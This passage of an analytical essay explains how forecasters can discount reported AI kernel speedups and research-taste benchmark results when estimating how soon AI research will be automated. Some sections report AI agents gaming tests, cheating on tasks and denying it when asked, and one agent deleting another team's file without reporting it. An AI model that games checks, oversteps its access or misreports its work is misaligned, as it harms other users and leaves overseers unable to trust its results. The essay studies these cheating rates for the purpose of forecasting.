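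Each attempt can use one H100 for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who used the same coding model and had the same limits. Models are compared with the best human attempt on each task. If a model needs 20 hours to reach a result that took that attempt 40, its compute multiplier is 2×.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3× (95% confidence interval 1.15× to 4.37×), whereas GPT-4 had scored 0.03×. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. These results count against the blog post's prediction that choosing experiments would be automated late, at least for problems of this size.

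As a rough comparison, a kernel that cuts the time of every experiment by 1% is equivalent to a compute multiplier of about 1.01× on this scale. Opus 5.5's advantage over the best expert's choices is more than 80 times as large, measured logarithmically. If even a small part of that advantage carries over to a real lab, it is worth much more than AlphaEvolve's kernel.

The models' final results have improved much more slowly, doubling relative to the expert's score every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends are possible because progress usually slows late in an attempt. If the expert spends the last 20 hours on a tiny improvement, a model that does only slightly better overall may pass the expert's final score in half the time.

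Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 official submissions by models, and none contained a component that was new to the research literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so the result doesn't show that people are more inventive. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time for a new idea to produce a benefit.

### Kernel skill and research skill

The same model can be good at both, since Opus 5.5 had the top TasteVal score and also wrote Amazon's CompoundingKernel entries, the strongest kernel result so far. But the two skills haven't improved at the same rate. On four TasteVal tasks, the multiplier rose eightfold from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, from 0.14× to 1.12×. Anthropic's kernel score rose only 1.7-fold from Opus 4.5 to Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers comparable to Opus 5 at AI research.

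General ability probably explains most of the connection between kernel records and research skill. The TasteVal multiplier correlates closely with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A forecaster who already knows a model's score on that index may therefore learn little about the model's research skill from another kernel record.

Like kernel tasks, TasteVal also gives models a reliable score quickly, usually in under ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12× to 0.54×. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the human experts had been able to see their scores. Still, we would expect such a drop if models depend heavily on quick feedback.

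Epoch AI's staff tested models on their own work, which is harder to score. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe tasks such as planning research projects and graphic design, which they judged by the standards they apply to people. In October the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

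The average scores are an imperfect guide to what models could do in a lab, because Epoch AI studies AI rather than building it and graphic design has little to do with AI research. The gap between the two leading models is more informative, since Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% even though they roughly tie on the Capabilities Index. If an index built from many benchmarks can fail to show a difference that large, a kernel benchmark alone probably wouldn't show it either.

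## How forecasters should discount a reported speedup

A forecaster who reads that AI has made a kernel twice as fast has to decide how much to change their estimate of when AI will automate AI research. Six checks can help, some of which give a number while others need judgement.

| Check | What to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Time the kernel against well-tuned code at the same precision | A number: the corrected speedup |
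| Hardware limit | Compare the running time with the speed-of-light bound | A number that can expose a false result but can't confirm a true one |
| Exploit audit | Test the kernel on hidden inputs and new sizes, then read its code | A judgement: the probability of an exploit |
| Fresh measurement | Time the kernel and the baseline again on one machine | A number: the speedup without lucky timings |
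| Share of running time | Find how much of a real workload the kernel takes up and apply Amdahl's law | A number: the saving in total time |
| Research pace | Convert the saving into days of ordinary progress | A number of days, plus a judgement about whether research gains them |

It makes sense to check the hardware limit first, because that takes only a few minutes with the chip's data sheet. Checking the baseline, exploits and timing requires the code. If a company publishes only a speedup, a forecaster has to estimate the corrections for these from similar cases that outsiders could examine. The kernel's share of running time is often secret too, in which case a range is more honest than a single figure.

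Converting a speedup into days saved takes judgement because it assumes that the lab spends the saved time on research and that its engineers wouldn't soon have written an equally fast kernel. If they would have written one two months later, AI contributed only two months of savings.

### How likely a very large speedup is to be an exploit

Suppose developers submit 1,000 kernels and 14.5% of them are exploits, the share that NVIDIA's checks rejected on SOL-ExecBench. Suppose also that half of the exploits and 2% of the legitimate kernels score above 10×. The 145 exploits then produce about 73 results above 10×, and the 855 legitimate kernels about 17. So a result above 10× has about an 81% chance (73 out of 90) of coming from an exploit.

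The general formula is Bayes' rule:

P(exploit, given a result above 10×) = e × a ÷ [e × a + (1 − e) × b]

Here e is the share of submissions that are exploits, a is the share of exploits above 10×, and b is the share of legitimate kernels above 10×. Only e comes from a measurement. The other two rates are assumptions, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Exploits above 10× | If 0.5% of legitimate kernels exceed 10× | If 2% do | If 10% do |
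|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 46% | 14.5% |
| 25% | 89% | 68% | 30% |
| 50% | 94% | 81% | 46% |

In the top right corner, exploits and legitimate kernels are equally likely to exceed 10×, so a speedup above 10× doesn't help tell them apart, and the probability stays at 14.5%.

The 50% figure for exploits above 10× is probably too high for SOL-ExecBench. About 44% of the exploits that NVIDIA rejected used lower precision, which usually makes a kernel a few times faster at most. For half of all exploits to exceed 10×, nearly nine in ten of the rest would have to exceed it. The 2% figure for legitimate kernels may be too low for a new chip. Amazon's kernels averaged 9.19× on the 33 problems that use very low precision, so well over 2% of its legitimate kernels probably exceeded 10×. With 25% for exploits and 10% for legitimate kernels, the probability that a speedup above 10× is an exploit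 falls to 30%. For a single large matrix multiplication, even 2% is too high, because experts have tuned these operations for years.

The 14.5% is also the share of exploits among submissions before NVIDIA removed the ones it found. Suppose a verifier catches 90% of exploits and rejects no legitimate kernels. Of the original 1,000 submissions, 14.5 exploits remain. About 7 of those score above 10×, as do the same 17 legitimate kernels, so the probability that a result above 10× is an exploit drops from 81% to 30%. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether a result has passed a good verifier, although nobody knows what share of exploits any real verifier misses.

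The rate of cheating also changes with the setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat get accepted, 94% cheated. If the base rate of cheating is 33%, the 81% in the worked example rises to 92%.

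Many kernel searches let agents build on a shared archive of earlier attempts, as Vaid's experiments did, though Vaid didn't test kernel searches specifically. Removing exploits from the published results may not be enough if they stay in the archive, since 34% of agents cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem, with 70% doing so compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

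### From a 2× headline to days of progress

For a speedup of 2×, an unfair baseline is a more likely problem than an exploit. Suppose a company reports that AI made a kernel twice as fast as plain PyTorch and publishes nothing else. One available correction comes from KernelBench-Verified, where GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.43× to 0.88×. Scaling the headline by the same ratio gives:

2 × (0.88 ÷ 1.43) ≈ 1.23×

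Suppose the kernel takes up 20% of training time. By Amdahl's law, the new training time is 0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 1.23, or about 96.3% of the old one, a saving of about 3.7%. If algorithms become 3× as efficient each year, that saving is worth:

365 × ln(1 ÷ 0.963) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 13 days

Someone who took the headline to mean that AI had doubled effective compute would get 365 × ln(2) ÷ ln(3), or about 230 days. The table shows where the difference comes from.

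| How to read the reported 2× | Training time saved | Days of progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI doubled effective compute | 50% | 230 |
| AI doubled the speed of one kernel that takes 20% of training | 10% | 35 |
| The same kernel, after correcting the baseline | 3.7% | 13 |
| For comparison, an infinitely fast version of the kernel | 20% | 74 |

Accounting for the kernel's share of training time produces most of the reduction, and correcting the baseline then removes nearly two thirds of what is left. The 230-day figure can't be right, because even an infinitely fast kernel would be worth only 74 days.

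The 20% share is an assumption and may be too high for a frontier lab. AlphaEvolve's results implied that its kernel took up about 5% of Gemini's training time, and at that share the same speedup equals about three days of ordinary progress. The assumed pace of ordinary progress matters less. At 2.5× a year, the rate Tadepalli's estimates suggest, the 13 days become 15.

A forecaster who uses this ratio shouldn't subtract anything more for the kind of exploit that the hidden inputs catch. Zhang and colleagues' corrected average already excludes kernels that use those exploits, so deducting again would count them twice.

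### Why the ratio is not a constant

The ratio of 0.88 to 1.43 is about 0.62. Multiplying every reported kernel speedup by it would be a mistake, because it describes one model's first drafts on one set of tasks in 32-bit arithmetic, and it varies a lot within that test. On Level 1 the ratio was 0.66, which would reduce the reported 2× to 1.31×, worth 16 days. On Level 2 it was 0.51, which would give 1.02×, worth about one day.

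Other corrections were far larger. CUDA-L1's mean speedup fell from 17.7× to 3.12×, a ratio of 0.18. That ratio measures how much one timing loophole inflated an average that included some enormous values, so there is no reason to expect a modest speedup from a different developer to shrink by the same factor. Applying it to a reported 2× speedup would give the nonsensical result of 0.35×, a kernel almost three times slower than PyTorch.

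Some results need no baseline correction. NVIDIA timed Amazon's kernels against PyTorch code that agents had already optimised, so multiplying the 4.40× speedup by 0.62 would discount a result that came from a fair test. The ratio also discounts too heavily any kernels that lost to the corrected baseline only because they ran without TF32.

Forecasters should therefore borrow a ratio from another case only when nobody can rerun the result, and they should look for a case with the same kind of baseline, operation and precision. If the code is public, timing the kernel again will give a much better estimate.

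### When the discount is too large

The 13-day figure estimates what one kernel is worth, not how good AI is at writing kernels. A forecaster who discounts both by the same factor will probably underestimate AI's skill.

Published results can understate what a model can do, partly because they often come from weak agents. METR raised the average speedup from 1.05× to 1.81× using models that already existed, and GPT-5.5's 0.88× measures only first drafts. After all the corrections, a low score is a good estimate of what that agent did with that budget, but only a lower limit on what the model can do.

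Labs also have stronger models than the public can test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models to the company's benchmark index raised the estimated pace of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, without a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's argument that AI companies can run their models with roughly 10,000 times more computing power than outsiders can.

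Nobody has published kernel scores for these internal models, so forecasters can't calculate a correction, but even a short delay can matter. On TasteVal, the best models' efficiency at choosing experiments has recently doubled about every three months. If a lab's internal models follow the same trend, a public result from a model two months behind would understate their efficiency by a factor of about 1.6.

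People who discounted heavily have recently been wrong. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team didn't expect a substantial acceleration either. METR then estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. That estimate didn't rest on kernel headlines, so it doesn't make them more reliable, but a forecaster who finds that a reported kernel speedup is false shouldn't conclude that AI research is moving slowly.

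### Cheating rates differ between models

A discount for exploits should also depend on which model wrote the kernel. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of the tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan has published it for 20 models.

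*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test's scenarios take place in 11 software environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report this.

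The table uses each model's rate as the base rate in the earlier formula, again assuming that half of exploits and 2% of legitimate kernels exceed 10×. The rates for Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news article, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance that a result above 10× is an exploit |
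|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 52% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 68% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 85% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 98% |

The same reported speedup could deserve much more or less trust depending on the model that produced it. Amazon used Opus 5.5 for its kernels, so the model's low rate is mildly reassuring about that result.

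The percentages in the last column are only illustrative, because deleting another team's file has little in common with faking a kernel's run time. Kernel searches also give an agent hundreds of attempts and reward only speed, which may lead to cheating that a short office task doesn't. The tracker is more useful for ranking models than for estimating the base rate of cheating.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute caught all five frontier models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Most of them wouldn't admit it when asked, so a developer can't replace an audit by asking the model whether it cheated on its kernel.

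### What AI 2027 and METR's survey used

Published forecasts of automated AI research give kernel results little weight. AI 2027 came closest to using them. One method in its timelines forecast extrapolated scores on METR's RE-Bench to estimate when AI would master the benchmark's tasks, then added time for the gap between those tasks and real engineering work. Writing a fast kernel is one of RE-Bench's seven tasks, so kernel skill was a small part of one input, and that input was used only to predict when AI would be able to do all of a lab's coding.

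AI 2027's separate *Takeoff Forecast* covers what happens after that point. It considers an AI that makes the coding part of research about 100 times faster but leaves people to choose the experiments. It estimates that progress would become about 5 times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and discuss the results. The estimate comes from reasoning about the research process, and a warning added later says the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. If making all coding 100 times faster makes progress only 5 times faster, doubling the speed of one kernel should have very little effect on overall progress.

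In August 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of forecasting on general questions, how likely the pace of AI progress was to triple before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked how various test results would change these answers.

Both groups agreed that beating human experts on RE-Bench wouldn't tell them much, because many already expected it by 2027. One participant compared the benchmark to teaching to the test, which can raise scores without much transfer of skill. Another thought it didn't measure novelty or open-ended planning. But if AI could outdo human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median would rise from 8% to 18%, while the experts' would hardly move, from 20% to 20.5%. These medians are fragile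 because there were only 18 participants, and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

The reasoning about RE-Bench applies directly to kernel records, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI is about to automate AI research, and thinks another kernel record this year is 99% likely if that is true and 95% likely if it isn't. A new record would raise the forecaster's estimate only to 20.7%, because a record was expected either way. A year without one would lower the estimate to 4.8%, so kernel records are mainly useful as a rule-out test.

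A surprising result can still matter. A forecaster who thought agents were unlikely to beat Google's experts by 2026 should have updated when it happened, at least about kernel writing.

### CSET's ladder of tasks

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automated AI research in July 2025. The resulting report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), concludes that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is not enough to forecast how automation will develop.

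The report arranges research tasks on a ladder, roughly from the easiest to automate to the hardest:

1. Software and hardware engineering, which includes making code run faster
2. Conducting experiments
3. Ideation, which includes proposing experiments and drawing lessons from them
4. Strategy and leadership

Kernel work belongs on the lowest rung of the ladder. Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI moves from one rung to the next, since direct evidence about the top of the ladder may be scarce until shortly before full automation.

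When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. TasteVal now tests part of ideation, and its results imply that AI is moving up the rungs quickly. In 2024, an agent's kernel beat those of all the experts who attempted METR's task, and about two years later Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently on TasteVal than the best expert attempts. But both tests are narrow. In METR's latest update, by Kinniment and colleagues, models had to design new AI evaluations, a task much closer to real research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful.

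The workshop also helps explain why people interpret the same kernel result so differently. Those who expect fast progress can treat it as one more task that AI has taken over, which will speed up the automation of the rest, while those who expect slow progress can reply that AI is automating the tasks that are unusually easy to specify and check. Toner and colleagues found that each side could explain away contrary evidence this way, and they doubt that new data will settle the argument in advance.

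They put more hope in information from inside AI companies. For example, a company could disclose how much computing power it gives to experiments that AI designed, what share of improvements an AI would deserve first authorship for, and how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones. For kernels, it could disclose how much of the latest training run used AI-written kernels and how many days those kernels saved, which would replace the assumed 20% with a measurement.

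### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has changed its main evidence several times, but that evidence hasn't included kernel speedups. Its original forecasting model relied on METR's time horizon, which is the length of coding task that models can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this method's weaknesses huge, partly because nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough to automate a lab's coding. In August they added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up software engineers, and preferred the second.

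In their November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call METR's study of Anthropic the biggest single source of their change of view. They calculate that AI is now making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The main methods give these dates:

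| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speedup per point on the Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7× speedup now | February 2027 |

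None of these methods uses kernel results. Faster kernels could affect the forecast only by helping Anthropic's models improve sooner, so discrediting a reported kernel speedup does not weaken the forecast. The methods are also less independent than they appear in the table, because several use data from the same company.

METR's estimate is also a reported speedup, so a forecaster can ask about its baseline, as with a kernel. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR compared recent progress with Anthropic's pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true ratio were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration,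 or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

The choice of starting figure greatly affects the forecast. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, its contribution is 2^0.8, or about 1.74×, close to the group's 1.7×. Starting from 1.4× instead gives about 1.31×, roughly the top of the range Greenblatt had expected, and would remove most of the surprise behind the November forecast.

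That lower figure isn't clearly better. Other developers may have sped up less than Anthropic. Lorica also notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR saw internal evidence that it couldn't publish, although it says much of it had several plausible interpretations.
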